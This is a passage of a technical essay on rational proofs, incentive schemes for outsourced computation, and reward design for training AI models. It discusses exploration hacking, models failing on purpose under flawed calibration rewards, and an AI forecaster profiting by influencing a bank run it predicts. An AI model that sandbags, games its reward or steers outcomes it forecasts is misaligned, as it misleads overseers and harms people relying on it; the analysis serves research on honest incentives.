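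Researchers also disagree about which solution concept to use. Halpern and Teague's impossibility theorem depends on deleting weakly dominated strategies, and they note that it doesn't hold under some other standard solution concepts. Gillat Kol and Moni Naor argue that this deletion still allows protocols that seem irrational. Katz suggests requiring that a player's strategy remain best even if the others occasionally make mistakes. In *Efficient Rational Secret Sharing in Standard Communication Networks*, Fuchsbauer, Katz and Naccache adapt this requirement to players with limited computing power. Their protocols don't require players to send messages simultaneously, and they work even when messages can take any amount of time to arrive.

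As with rational arguments, cryptography causes a further problem because a player can always try to guess a key. If success is worth a billion dollars, one guess at a 128-bit key adds about $3 \times 10^{-30}$ dollars to the player's expected payoff. Even this is enough to destroy a Nash equilibrium. Ignoring small expected gains doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough prize makes the expected gain large too. Psomas and colleagues describe an auction in which honest bidding is an equilibrium if the cryptography is unbreakable. With real cryptography, bidders do better by bidding dishonestly to exploit unlikely events such as a correct guess.

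Their solution is to compare what a player would see over a limited number of plays. Let $\bar U$ be a player's average payoff over $m$ independent plays of the prescribed strategy, and $\bar U'$ its average over $m$ plays of some other strategy, while everyone else follows the protocol. In a "pseudo-Nash equilibrium",

$$\Pr[\bar U' \ge \bar U] - \Pr[\bar U \ge \bar U'] \le \epsilon$$

for every player and every deviation. Over a million plays, the chance of ever guessing the key is about $3 \times 10^{-33}$, so the size of the prize makes no difference. Psomas and colleagues prove that if a strategy is a Nash equilibrium with ideal cryptography, it becomes a pseudo-Nash equilibrium when real cryptography replaces the ideal kind. The proof allows assumptions about what computers can't do, but not about whether the parties are honest.

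A player who judges strategies this way overlooks tiny losses as well as unlikely gains. For example, a prover who played the counting protocol with 300 variables a million times would not notice that reporting a count off by one pays less than reporting the true count.

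## Audits, fines and verifiers with interests of their own

An employer who can't watch a worker can redo some of the work and fine the worker for mistakes, which is a more familiar remedy than a scoring rule. This requires a verifier that can do the whole job when it has to. No verifier can recount the satisfying assignments of a formula with 300 variables, but a client can usually rerun an ordinary program that it sends to a server to save time.

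### One audit in ten

Suppose a job costs the worker $c$ in effort and pays $r$, and the verifier redoes it with probability $p$. If the audit finds a wrong answer, the worker loses its pay and owes a fine $f$. An honest worker earns $r - c$. A worker that skips the job and is always wrong can expect $(1-p)r - pf$. Honesty is at least as profitable if

$$p \ge \frac{c}{r+f}.$$

With an effort cost of \$1, a payment of \$1.50 and a fine of \$8.50, honest and lazy workers both earn 50 cents a job on average if the verifier audits one job in ten, so it has to audit slightly more often than that. The same rate deters a worker that skips only half of its jobs, because it saves half as much and risks half as much. To audit only one job in a thousand, the verifier would have to raise the fine to \$998.50.

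Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues (2008), in *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation*, analyze such rules for a "boss" who hires contractors over the internet. They don't assume the boss knows what the work costs a contractor, so they require that cheating earn nothing. This replaces $c$ with $r$ in the formula and raises the audit rate in the example to 15 percent. A contractor also needs enough credit to cover the fine before getting a job, so large fines keep out contractors with little money.

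Audits work poorly when the answer is easy to guess. If the question is whether a radio recording contains signs of alien life, a contractor can always answer "no" and will almost always be right. If a guess is right with probability $q$, an audit exposes the guesser only with probability $1-q$, and the condition becomes

$$p \ge \frac{c}{(1-q)(r+f)}.$$

For $q = 0.9$, the boss in the example would have to audit every job. Belenkiy and colleagues therefore have the contractor also send a hash, a short fingerprint computed from all the intermediate results. A contractor that only guesses "no" has practically no chance of guessing the fingerprint too. The method relies on the unique inner state assumption, which Campanelli and Gennaro later used for rational proofs. This kind of cheating has happened in the SETI@home project, where someone released a modified program that did no computing and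 sent back bogus results.

Fines also restrain a malicious contractor, because it must stay solvent to keep getting jobs. If the client audits one job in ten, a contractor that sends only wrong answers still earns 50 cents a job and can continue indefinitely. If the client audits three in ten, the contractor can afford to be wrong on at most half of its jobs, even if the right answers cost it nothing. This limits the damage but is a much weaker guarantee than soundness.

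### Two workers set against each other

The boss can avoid most audits by giving each job to two contractors and redoing it only if their answers differ. A contractor that expects the other to work does best by working too. But if both answer "no" without looking, their answers agree and the boss pays both. Belenkiy and colleagues remove this second equilibrium by offering a bounty to a contractor that is right when the other is wrong. They set the bounty to at least $r/(1-q)$, which is \$15 in the example with easy guesses.

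Dong, Wang and colleagues applied the idea to cloud companies in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017). They estimated that moving to the cloud saved a business 50 to 69 percent of its computing costs, so it could afford to pay two clouds for the same job but probably not three. Under their "Prisoner's contract", each cloud pays a deposit, and a cheating cloud's deposit, minus some costs, goes to an honest one. Suppose the deposit is \$8.50 and the other amounts are as before. Two clouds that agree on a false answer get \$1.50 each. If one secretly does the work, it can make up to \$9, so neither can trust the other.

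The clouds can restore trust with a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. In a "Colluder's contract", each cloud puts down a second deposit that it loses if it breaks the agreement. A second deposit above \$7.50 makes betrayal unprofitable again. Dong and colleagues counter this with a "Traitor's contract", in which the client rewards one cloud, and only one, for reporting the plot and spares it the penalty. The traitor still submits the false answer as agreed, so it keeps its second deposit. Each cloud knows that the other would report the plot, so neither proposes one. Running each contract on the Ethereum blockchain cost less than a dollar in 2017. The scheme still needs a trusted third party to settle disputes, though rational clouds never cause any.

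*Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) removes the need for anyone to redo the job. Two provers each send an answer and a hash that commits them to a full record of the run. If the two submissions match, both provers get a small payment. If they differ, the verifier narrows the dispute to a tiny part of the record, as in a refereed game, and checks that part itself. A prover that wins the dispute gets a much larger payment. For a program that runs for $T$ steps in $S$ units of memory, the verifier's work is proportional to $\log S + \log T$. Telling the truth is the only equilibrium, even if the provers can talk to each other. This no longer holds if they can make binding promises to share the money, as they do in a Colluder's contract.

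A small mistake costs more under an audit than under a scoring rule. In the first example, any wrong answer costs the worker a dollar on average, whether it is off by one or by a million. Under Brier's rule, a prover whose count is off by one may lose almost nothing. But a verifier that uses a scoring rule never redoes the job and needs neither a deposit nor a second worker. Kong and colleagues object that most papers on rational proofs leave the prover's computing costs out of the incentives.

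### A verifier that chooses its own coins

A verifier that pays for answers would rather pay less. In an audit, it could falsely claim to have found a mistake and keep the fine. In a rational proof, the verifier tosses the coins that determine the payment, and *Rational Proofs against Rational Verifiers* (Inasawa and Yasunaga, 2017) shows how it can profit by misreporting the results.

They examine a protocol by Guo and co-authors for circuits of threshold gates. It resembles the earlier protocol for a two-party election, except that the prover reports only whether each gate outputs 1 or 0. For a gate that outputs 1 when at least $t$ of its $m$ inputs are 1, the verifier treats a report of 1 as a forecast of $t/m$ and a report of 0 as a forecast of $(t-1)/m$. The verifier then picks one of the gate's inputs at random, pays by Brier's rule and moves on to the gate that produces that input.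 Since the verifier pays something at every gate, it can save money by picking a path that reaches the circuit's input early.

Even if all paths are equally long, the verifier may pay less on some than on others. Inasawa and Yasunaga give an example in which a top gate takes its inputs from two lower gates with four inputs each. The first lower gate needs at least two 1s and has none, while the second needs at least one and has four. An honest report about either gate counts as a forecast of 1/4, which scores 15/8 for the first gate, where it is close to the truth, but only 7/8 for the second, where it is far off. A verifier that knows the inputs can therefore pay less by claiming that its coins chose the second gate every time.

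This saves the verifier money but removes the prover's reason to tell the truth, so the verifier can no longer rely on the answer. Suppose the top gate is an "and" whose true output is 0. If the verifier is equally likely to pick either lower gate, reporting 0 scores 1.5 on average and reporting 1 scores 1. If the prover expects the verifier to pick the second gate every time, reporting 1 scores 2 and reporting 0 still scores 1.5.

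Inasawa and Yasunaga's remedy is to have the two parties toss the coins together. The prover picks a random number and sends its hash, which commits the prover to the number without revealing it. The verifier replies with a random number of its own, and the sum of the two determines the next gate. The sum is random as long as at least one of them picks at random. If the prover later reveals a number that doesn't match the hash, it gets nothing. Neither side can gain more than a negligible amount by deviating, provided the hash behaves like a random function.

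They also compress the protocol to three messages, however deep the circuit is, and this step looks unsound. The verifier sends all its numbers at once, so the prover knows the whole path before it reports on any gate below the top. In the earlier majority of majorities, the true answer was "yes" although only 15 of the 32 assignments satisfied the formula. A prover that knows which assignment the verifier will test earns the most by calling the branch a "yes" if that assignment satisfies the formula and a "no" otherwise. Its best opening answer is therefore "no". The theorem's proof covers provers that look for collisions in the hash, but not provers that use this advance knowledge. Tossing the coins one layer at a time avoids the problem but takes a round for each layer.

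A verifier could still refuse to pay, because the definition only assumes that payment follows automatically from the conversation. In *Fiat-Shamir Goes Rational*, Campanelli and Datta suggest leaving the payment to a smart contract. But blockchains work best with single-message proofs, and nearly all rational proofs with a fast verifier need several rounds.

The usual way to shorten a classical proof is the Fiat–Shamir transform, which replaces the verifier's coin flips with a hash of the conversation so far. The prover can then work out the verifier's questions alone and see which few input bits the verifier will read. This lets the prover reuse an honest proof for one input to earn the full payment for another input that differs only in an unread bit, even if the right answer is different. Including a hash of the whole input in the calculation prevents this, but Campanelli and Datta found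 other attacks on two established protocols, in which a false claim earns nearly as much as an honest proof.

### If nobody cheats, nobody checks

Even a verifier that never misreports anything may stop checking. Suppose the boss in the first example decides job by job whether to audit. An audit costs \$1. If the answer is wrong, the boss collects the \$8.50 fine and doesn't have to pay the contractor \$1.50, a gain of \$10. Leaving aside the harm from a wrong answer, an audit is worthwhile only if at least one answer in ten is wrong. Once the threat of audits has made all the contractors honest, the boss has no reason to audit, but if the audits stop, the contractors have no reason to work. In equilibrium, contractors cheat on one job in ten and the boss audits one in ten.

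Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. In *It Takes Two*, Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) trace the name to a 2015 paper on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together, each supposedly checking what the others add. Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* that Ethereum at the time paid its miners nothing for checking, and a miner that spent a long time on it fell behind in the race to add the next block. Zhao and colleagues prove that if checking has a cost, honest work always passes and the verifier reports only "success" or "fail", then no payment rule can make honesty by both sides a stable outcome without randomization. When the prover is certain to be honest, a verifier that reports "success" without checking gets the same payment as one that checks, and saves the cost.

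Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, consider two simple remedies and reject both. Paying people to check gives them no reason to check properly, and paying them for errors attracts nobody if errors are rare. Their system, TrueBit, plants errors. On about one task in a thousand, chosen unpredictably, the worker must submit a wrong answer, and whoever reports it wins a jackpot. If a check costs \$1, the jackpot must be at least \$1000 for checking to pay. (The paper describes the jackpot as fair pay "times" the error rate, but a verifier breaks even only if the pay is divided by the rate.)

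TrueBit caps the jackpot at a third of its fund, so a \$1000 jackpot requires a fund of \$3000. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would have to pay 5 to 50 times the cost of the computation itself to cover verification. Workers must also leave deposits larger than the expected jackpot, because otherwise one might submit a wrong answer on purpose and challenge it under another name. Kong and colleagues conclude that workers in TrueBit would still shirk with a small probability. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes replacing the jackpots. Several workers would do each task, and each would submit a hash of its run mixed with a secret, to show that it had not copied the result.

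Planted errors don't help if nobody can tell whether a reported error is real. Zhao and colleagues therefore combine planted errors with peer prediction, which pays each verifier according to how its report compares with those of others. Verifiers that check and report honestly at least cover their costs on average, and those that don't check earn nothing. This holds only if the other verifiers are honest.

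### Paying for machine learning

The dilemma is especially troublesome for machine learning, where checking takes a lot of computation. Campanelli and Datta estimate that a cryptographic proof typically takes at least a thousand times the original computation, so proving that a company had carried out a \$1 million training run correctly would cost at least \$1 billion. Payment schemes take less computation but have weaker guarantees. Zhao and colleagues report that in opML, a blockchain protocol for checking the outputs of trained models, a constant fraction of provers cheat in equilibrium. They also describe an incentive scheme for training in which the verifier samples the work but still has to repeat at least a fixed number of passes through the training data.

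*Verde* (2025) uses disputes instead of samples. Several trainers run the same job, and if their results differ, a referee finds out who is wrong. The client pays for at least two training runs, but the referee doesn't have to repeat the whole job. This method works only if honest trainers always get identical results, which computers don't guarantee. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ comes out as 0 and $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ as 1, and different chips may add the same numbers in different orders. *Verde* therefore includes a software library, RepOps, that makes the calculations reproducible.

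The guarantee requires at least one honest trainer, and trainers that rent the same data center might all fail in the same way. *Verde* leaves open how to pay trainers for the original computation and for exposing a dishonest competitor. A smart contract on Ethereum could serve as the referee, settling disputes and making the payments, but *Verde* leaves this to future work because Ethereum's virtual machine has no built-in support for floating-point numbers.

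## Trained AI models as reward-maximizing provers

A company that trains an AI model for a client works for a fee, and the model receives something similar. In reinforcement learning, a program or a person scores each of the model's replies, and the training algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The score, called a reward, is not money, but as Azar and Micali remark, the prover in a rational proof can be any process that outputs the $y$ that maximizes a random function $R(x, y)$.

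If training reliably produced models that maximize their reward, a trainer could use the payment rule of a rational proof as the reward and get correct answers to questions nobody can check.

### From payments to rewards

| Rational proof | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| The prover's strategy | The policy: how likely the model is to give each possible reply to each input |
| The payment | The reward |
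| The verifier's coin tosses | Any randomness in the scoring |
| The prover's best response | The policy at the end of training |

The last row is the doubtful one. A rational prover picks the best message for the input in front of it. Training looks for a setting $\theta$ of the model's internal numbers that maximizes the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\,[R(x, y)],$$

where $D$ is the distribution of training inputs and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. The two agree if some setting gives the best reply to every input and training finds it. Otherwise, training may give up reward on rare inputs to gain more on common ones. The trained model also usually gets no reward when someone later uses it, so the user relies on habits that it formed in training. (It may also have picked up aims other than reward.)

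### Where training can miss the best reply

In a rational proof, the true answer must earn more than any other answer. Many training rewards don't meet this condition. For example, if a model states an answer and a confidence level but is rewarded only for getting the answer right, every confidence level earns the same reward, and nothing discourages the model from always claiming to be certain. Ties are harder to remove in open-ended tasks. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of research advice, where many suggestions may look equally good and a model could pick a harmful one without losing reward.

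The prover must also be able to find the best answer. Azar and Micali assume the prover has unlimited computing power and leave open whether a verifier can tell a prover that knows the answer from one that can't compute it. In the research they cite on testing forecasters, Sandroni showed that an ignorant forecaster has some chance of passing any test that a knowledgeable one passes, but Fortnow and Vohra found an efficient test that forecasters with limited computing power can't pass. In the counting protocol, a model that can't count will report its best guess.

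Even when a model is capable of a reply, the training algorithm can reinforce it only if the model produces it during training. For example, suppose a model is trained on satisfiable formulas with a price list that pays one dollar for a satisfying assignment and fifty cents for the reply "unsatisfiable". Early on, perhaps one in ten of the assignments it writes down is right, and it doesn't check them before replying. Writing down an assignment then earns ten cents on average and "unsatisfiable" earns fifty, so training makes "unsatisfiable" more common. Soon the model hardly ever writes down an assignment, which leaves the algorithm few correct ones to reinforce. Brier's rule reduces this problem because a nearly correct count earns nearly as much as the true one, so the model can improve gradually.

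A model could also deliberately withhold its best answers so that training can't reinforce them. UK AISI calls this "exploration hacking" when a player in a debate does it. A prover that only maximizes its payment has no reason to do this, since its best answer also earns the highest payment.

### How much a reward can teach

In the counting protocol, a rational prover compares expected payments, but a training algorithm receives only individual payments, each of which depends on one random test assignment.

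Let $p$ be the true fraction of satisfying assignments, and compare an honest report of $p$ with a false report of $p + d$. If the trainer scores both against the same test result $b$, the honest report earns more by

$$\bigl[2 - 2(b-p)^2\bigr] - \bigl[2 - 2(b-p-d)^2\bigr] = 2d^2 - 4d(b-p).$$

The average of this difference is $2d^2$, the familiar loss from a wrong count. Its variance is $16d^2p(1-p)$, so after $N$ tests the average difference still has a typical error of $4d\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. This error shrinks to the size of the difference itself when

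$$N = \frac{4p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

At that point the honest report is ahead about 84 percent of the time.

The trainer could learn just as much about which report is right by tallying the test results as by comparing the payments. By the first formula, the honest report earns more over a batch of tests exactly when the share of satisfying assignments is closer to $p$ than to $p+d$.

For the formula with three variables, telling a count of five from a count of four takes about 60 tests, although there are only eight assignments to check. With 20 variables and $p$ near one half, detecting an error of one takes about $10^{12}$ tests, while a full count takes about $10^6$. If the trainer scores the two reports on different assignments, the random choice of assignments adds further noise. Telling five from six then takes about 300 tests of each report, instead of 60 shared ones.

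A verifier can make a self-interested prover care about a small loss by multiplying all its payments, but this doesn't help in training, where it multiplies the noise by the same factor as the difference in reward.

Rewards can correct a habit more easily when it affects many formulas, because the trainer can spread the tests over all of them. If a model knows the right fractions but always overstates them by 0.1, about 100 rewards are enough to reveal the problem. Teaching a model to count exactly is harder if it can estimate instead. An estimate from $m$ random assignments has an average squared error of $p(1-p)/m$, and substituting this for $d^2$ gives $N = 4m$. The trainer would therefore need about four million formulas for the rewards to favor exact counting over an estimate from a million assignments.

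A trainer that knows the right answers doesn't need random tests. It can count the satisfying assignments of a formula with 20 variables once and then reward only exact matches, so a single reward separates the true count from one that is off by one. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives similar advice for models that choose among fixed options. Reinforcement learning is suitable when the trainer sees only how the chosen option turned out. If the trainer knows the right option, scoring the model's probabilities directly against it reaches the same optimum without sampling noise.

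A model trained on small formulas might also count correctly in larger ones, but the scoring rule would contribute almost nothing to that and could not be used to check the answers. Such rewards can get a model to report what it already knows or can work out by generalizing from easier cases, but they are a poor way to produce exact knowledge that neither the model nor the trainer has.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

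The prover in the counting protocol can't influence the outcome it forecasts, because the verifier chooses the test assignment by flipping coins and the formula determines the result. A prover that forecasts events in the world may be able to influence them. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that McCarthy explicitly assumed in his 1956 work on scoring rules that neither the forecaster nor the person paying could affect the event.

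Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. If the AI announces a probability $q$, the actual probability becomes

$$f(q) = q - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(q - 0.1)(q - 0.6)(q - 0.9).$$

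Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast honest if it matches what the AI believes once the forecast is public. Here, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are honest. If the newspaper pays by Brier's rule, on the usual scale from zero to two dollars, the AI can expect the following amounts.

| Forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected payment in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 1.844 |
| 10% (honest) | 10% | 1.820 |
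| 60% (honest) | 60% | 1.520 |
| 90% (honest) | 90% | 1.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 1.892 |

The forecaster earns the most under Brier's rule by predicting that a run is certain. That forecast is inaccurate, and it makes a run more than nine times as likely as the honest forecast of 10 percent would. Brier's rule pays most when the outcome is easy to predict, and this forecaster can make the outcome easy to predict by influencing it.

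Replacing Brier's rule doesn't generally solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations in which the only honest forecast is not the highest-scoring one. Under fairly mild assumptions, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it gives some outcome probability zero. In their simulations with a quadratic rule, errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common. For yes-or-no forecasts with limited influence on the outcome, they can design rules that make the highest-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, but they show that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had also found a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation of yes-or-no outcomes, in a model that includes audits.

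Honesty depends on the training method as well as the rule. Suppose the newspaper retrains its AI each time to match how often runs followed the last forecast. A forecast of 50 percent leads to a run 47.6 percent of the time, so the next forecast is 47.6 percent, and later ones drift down to the honest 10 percent. From 70 percent, they would drift up to 90. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this kind of retraining and several other methods lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts. Reinforcement learning that adjusts the forecast in small steps to raise the payment would instead move it from 50 percent past 10 to about 3 percent, and from 60 percent up to 100.

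Sometimes no honest forecast exists. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid cases is above one half, and distancing always prevents them, so every forecast is wrong. The forecaster can avoid this by giving two forecasts, one with distancing and one without, because neither depends on what the officials decide. But ordinary scoring rules still don't generally reward correct reports, because the forecaster is scored only on the option the officials choose, and its forecasts influence that choice. Boeken and colleagues propose either tying the score to the decision-maker's interests or scoring with an unbiased estimate of how far the forecast is from the distribution it brings about.

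### Confidence in one's own answers

A model that states its confidence in an answer also chooses the answer, so it influences the outcome it is predicting. Brier's rule alone would give it an incentive to answer hard questions wrongly on purpose. If the answer is right with probability $p$ and the model reports $p$, its expected score, as a negative squared error, is $-p(1-p)$. On a hard question, the model can raise this to zero by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

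Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a point for a right answer:

$$R = a - (q - a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. The best $q$ is still $p$, and the expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$. The model therefore does best to give the answer most likely to be right and to report its true chance of being right. Chen and colleagues' team of provers, which chose the assignment that it would have to forecast, needed an extra test for the same reason.

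Once the model has given its answer, that answer is either right or wrong, so strictly speaking $p$ is 0 or 1. Damani and colleagues note that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain which it is. The reward therefore encourages the model to report how reliable its own answers are, a more modest task than reporting the count in a rational proof.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions, one or both of the relevant paragraphs were missing. Calibration error in the table is the gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, averaged over groups of answers with similar confidence.

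| Reward in training | Right answers | Calibration error | Right answers on six other datasets | Calibration error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier's rule | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model that got 63 percent of answers right would have a calibration error of 0.37 if it always claimed to be certain. Correcting such a large error takes little data, since by the earlier calculation about seven questions are enough to show that confidence is 0.37 too high. Showing an error of 0.03 takes about a thousand. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyze its uncertainty lowered its error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. A separate model trained directly on which answers were right did nearly as well on the original questions, with an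 error of 0.07.

The error of 0.21 on the unfamiliar datasets is still large, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

The reward can encourage wrong answers if the Brier penalty is too large relative to the reward for correctness. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, multiplied the penalty by a factor $k$. With confidence near zero, a right answer then earns about $1-k$ and a wrong one about 0, so for $k$ above 1 a model that expects to fail earns more by deliberately answering wrongly. With $k = 2$, the expected reward for an answer with calibrated confidence $p$ is $2p^2 - p$, which is negative when $p$ is between 0 and one half.

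They trained a Qwen model with three billion parameters on similar questions. With $k = 2$, its accuracy on hard questions was 10 percent, compared with 21 percent under a reward for correctness alone. On easy questions, accuracy fell from 63 to 53 percent. With $k = 1$, which is Damani and colleagues' reward, accuracy hardly changed. Without any reward for correctness, accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset. Some models trained with flawed rewards replied "Unknown" with confidence 0.

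These models did not always learn the policy with the highest reward. On one set of math problems, the reward with $k = 2$ hardly reduced accuracy, although the model solved only about a third of the hard problems and could have increased its reward by failing on purpose. On another set, accuracy fell to almost zero even on easy problems, although the model could have solved 53 percent of them. Attempting them all with a stated confidence of 0.53 would have produced a slightly higher reward than giving up.

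The theorem for $k = 1$ also describes only the optimum. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the comparison on six sets of math problems. Adding the Brier penalty reduced accuracy from 56.9 to 54.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 59.5 to 52.1 percent for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Lee and Lee's own reward has the model also state its confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is right, the reward penalizes differences between the model's confidence in its answer and in its reasoning. When the answer is wrong, it penalizes high confidence in the reasoning. This reward recovered most of the lost accuracy and reduced the calibration error of Qwen2.5-7B on other subjects from 0.20 to 0.16.

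But the new reward is no longer proper, so a model can earn more by misreporting its confidence. If both penalties have weight 1, a model with a 50 percent chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of 40 percent. This bias toward caution may help in practice because the models are usually overconfident.

### Training provers to convince a verifier

A trainer can reward a model for proofs instead of answers. In 2021 Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games, in which both parties are neural networks. The prover sends one message about a problem and the verifier accepts or rejects. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) report in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained language models in this game over several rounds of reinforcement learning. The helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool, though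 Kirchner and colleagues mainly wanted to make solutions easier for people to follow.

Hammond and Adam-Day show that an equilibrium of this game need not be a valid proof system, and vice versa. They propose games with more rounds, which in theory can handle every problem in PSPACE with one prover and in NEXP with two, as classical interactive proofs do. They test such games on a small graph problem and on checking computer code. None of the seven protocols they compare is a rational proof.

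Hammond and Adam-Day's verifier is also trained, using examples with known answers and usually by reducing its average error. A verifier that is right on average may still accept some false claims from a prover that looks for its mistakes, so they also consider training against the worst case, which is closer to classical soundness.

Amit and colleagues (2024) avoid this difficulty in their work on self-proving models by training a model to prove to a fixed verifier that each answer is correct. This resembles Azar and Micali's first arrangement, which pays a dollar for every accepted proof. If the verifier is sound, it remains so however the training turns out, and a badly trained model only fails to produce proofs that the verifier accepts, whereas in the counting protocol it gives a wrong count and the verifier accepts it.

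## When the verifier relies on human judgement

A self-proving model needs a verifier that follows fixed, explicit rules. For many questions, nobody can write such rules. A person has to decide whether a contract clause is fair or a summary is misleading, and people have time for only a limited number of these decisions. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use the example of a language model that drafts long legal contracts. Every passage has to be right, but reading a whole contract takes a person a long time and produces only one training reward.

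Theorists treat the judge as an oracle, a black box that anyone can question without seeing how it works. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) defines the oracle as always giving the same answer to the same question, regardless of earlier questions, although real judges get tired and change their minds. The model also lets the prover consult the oracle freely, which amounts to assuming that an AI system can predict the judge.

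### Questions that a judge cannot answer

In the classical proof of a count, the verifier replaced $x_1$ with a random number such as 7, and at the end it computed the polynomial's last value itself, which it could do because it had the formula. Suppose a judge replaces the formula. Each variable now represents whether a contract includes some optional clause, and the judge decides whether the resulting contract is fair. The judge can consider a contract with or without a price cap, but a contract whose price-cap variable equals 7 makes no sense.

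The verifier could try to extend the judge's rulings to such values using the only polynomial that agrees with all the rulings and has degree at most one in each variable. But the polynomial's value at a random point is a weighted sum of all $2^n$ rulings, so with 30 optional clauses the judge would have to read about a billion contracts. The prover could report the sum instead, but the verifier could not check it.

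A result relativizes if it remains true when all parties have access to the same arbitrary oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. In 1994 Richard Chang and colleagues proved that, with probability one, a random oracle creates problems that a machine with polynomial memory can solve but that have no interactive proof. MIP = NEXP, whose proof also relies on polynomials, does not relativize either.

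UK AISI's alignment team has therefore proposed the heuristic that a result about interactive proofs has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety. The team attaches several caveats. It has not defined exactly what counts as a non-relativizing result. Someone may find a useful application of such a result, which would be welcome because methods that don't relativize are often stronger. The heuristic applies only when the verifier is something like a human, so it doesn't cover self-proving models with a formal verifier. A result that relativizes may also be useless in practice, because an oracle that everyone can consult represents the limits of human intuition but not the machine's.

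### One ruling for a rational prover

The price list for satisfiability works with any oracle, including a human judge. Suppose a contract has 10,000 passages. The verifier offers a dollar for a passage that the judge rejects and fifty cents for the reply "there is none". The judge reads at most one passage, and a prover that knows how the judge would rule earns fifty cents less for a wrong answer than for a correct one.

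The verifier can't rely on so little human judgement when the prover is adversarial. If one passage is bad and the prover denies it, a judge who reads 100 random passages has a one percent chance of finding it. Chen, Kalai and Xi cite a 2025 theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof can efficiently verify every computation that consults an oracle.

The counting protocol also works here, because the verifier only has to draw one contract at random and ask the judge about it. RIP = PSPACE needs a new argument, based on random sampling, because the earlier proof relied on paying the prover a dollar for an accepted classical proof. The protocol below combines Brier's rule with Musatov and Potapov's method for nested majorities, in which the prover gives the outer answer first and earns less for it. They don't state the result for oracles, but it follows from a short derivation.

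Suppose a company asks whether there is a policy for which every objection has a reply that the judge accepts. In this example, there are two policies, two objections to each policy and two replies to each objection.

1. The prover states how many of the two policies withstand every objection. The verifier picks a policy at random and reveals it.
2. The prover states how many of the two objections to that policy have an acceptable reply. The verifier picks an objection at random and reveals it.
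3. The prover states how many of the two replies to that objection the judge would accept. The verifier picks one at random and asks the judge about it.

With $n$ variables, let $c_i$ be the count that the prover states for the $i$-th. The verifier treats $c_i/2$ as a forecast of $b_i$, which is 1 if the randomly drawn value makes the rest of the formula true and 0 if not. It finds the last of these bits, $b_n$, by evaluating the formula once with the judge's help. It takes each earlier $b_i$ from the prover's next statement: a "there is" needs a count of at least one, and a "for all" needs a count of two. The payment is

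$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,n-i}\left[2 - 2\left(\frac{c_i}{2} - b_i\right)^2\right], \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{8}.$$

A false count moves the forecast by at least 1/2, which lowers the prover's expected payment by at least $2 \times (1/2)^2 = 1/2$ times that payment's weight. The lie can also change the bit that decides the next outer payment, but this gains the prover at most $2\gamma = 1/4$ times the same weight. It affects no other payment, because the verifier draws all the values itself. The prover therefore does best to tell the truth about the innermost variable, whatever it said before. Given that, it also does best to tell the truth about the next variable out, and so on. The argument works for any $\gamma$ below 1/4.

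Suppose only the second policy withstands both objections, so the true answer is "yes". A prover that says "none" in step 1 and tells the truth afterward loses about 0.8 cents on average. If the verifier draws the second policy, the prover could cover up the lie by claiming that one of the objections has no acceptable reply. That would recover about 3.1 cents of the outer payment but cost 6.25 cents of the middle one.

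The verifier evaluates the formula only on true-or-false values, so the argument holds for every oracle. Conversely, a machine with polynomial memory and access to the same oracle can go through all the possible conversations. With polynomially many rounds, one rational prover therefore covers exactly PSPACE relative to every oracle, which is not true of one adversarial prover.

The payment still discourages lying when the judge makes random errors. If each evaluation independently has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, a false innermost count loses the prover at least 0.3 and gains it at most 0.25. But if the judge makes consistent mistakes, the prover will reproduce them, because it is paid to predict the judge.

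The weakness is again the size of the loss. A wrong final answer may cost the prover only

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot 8^{-(n-1)}$$

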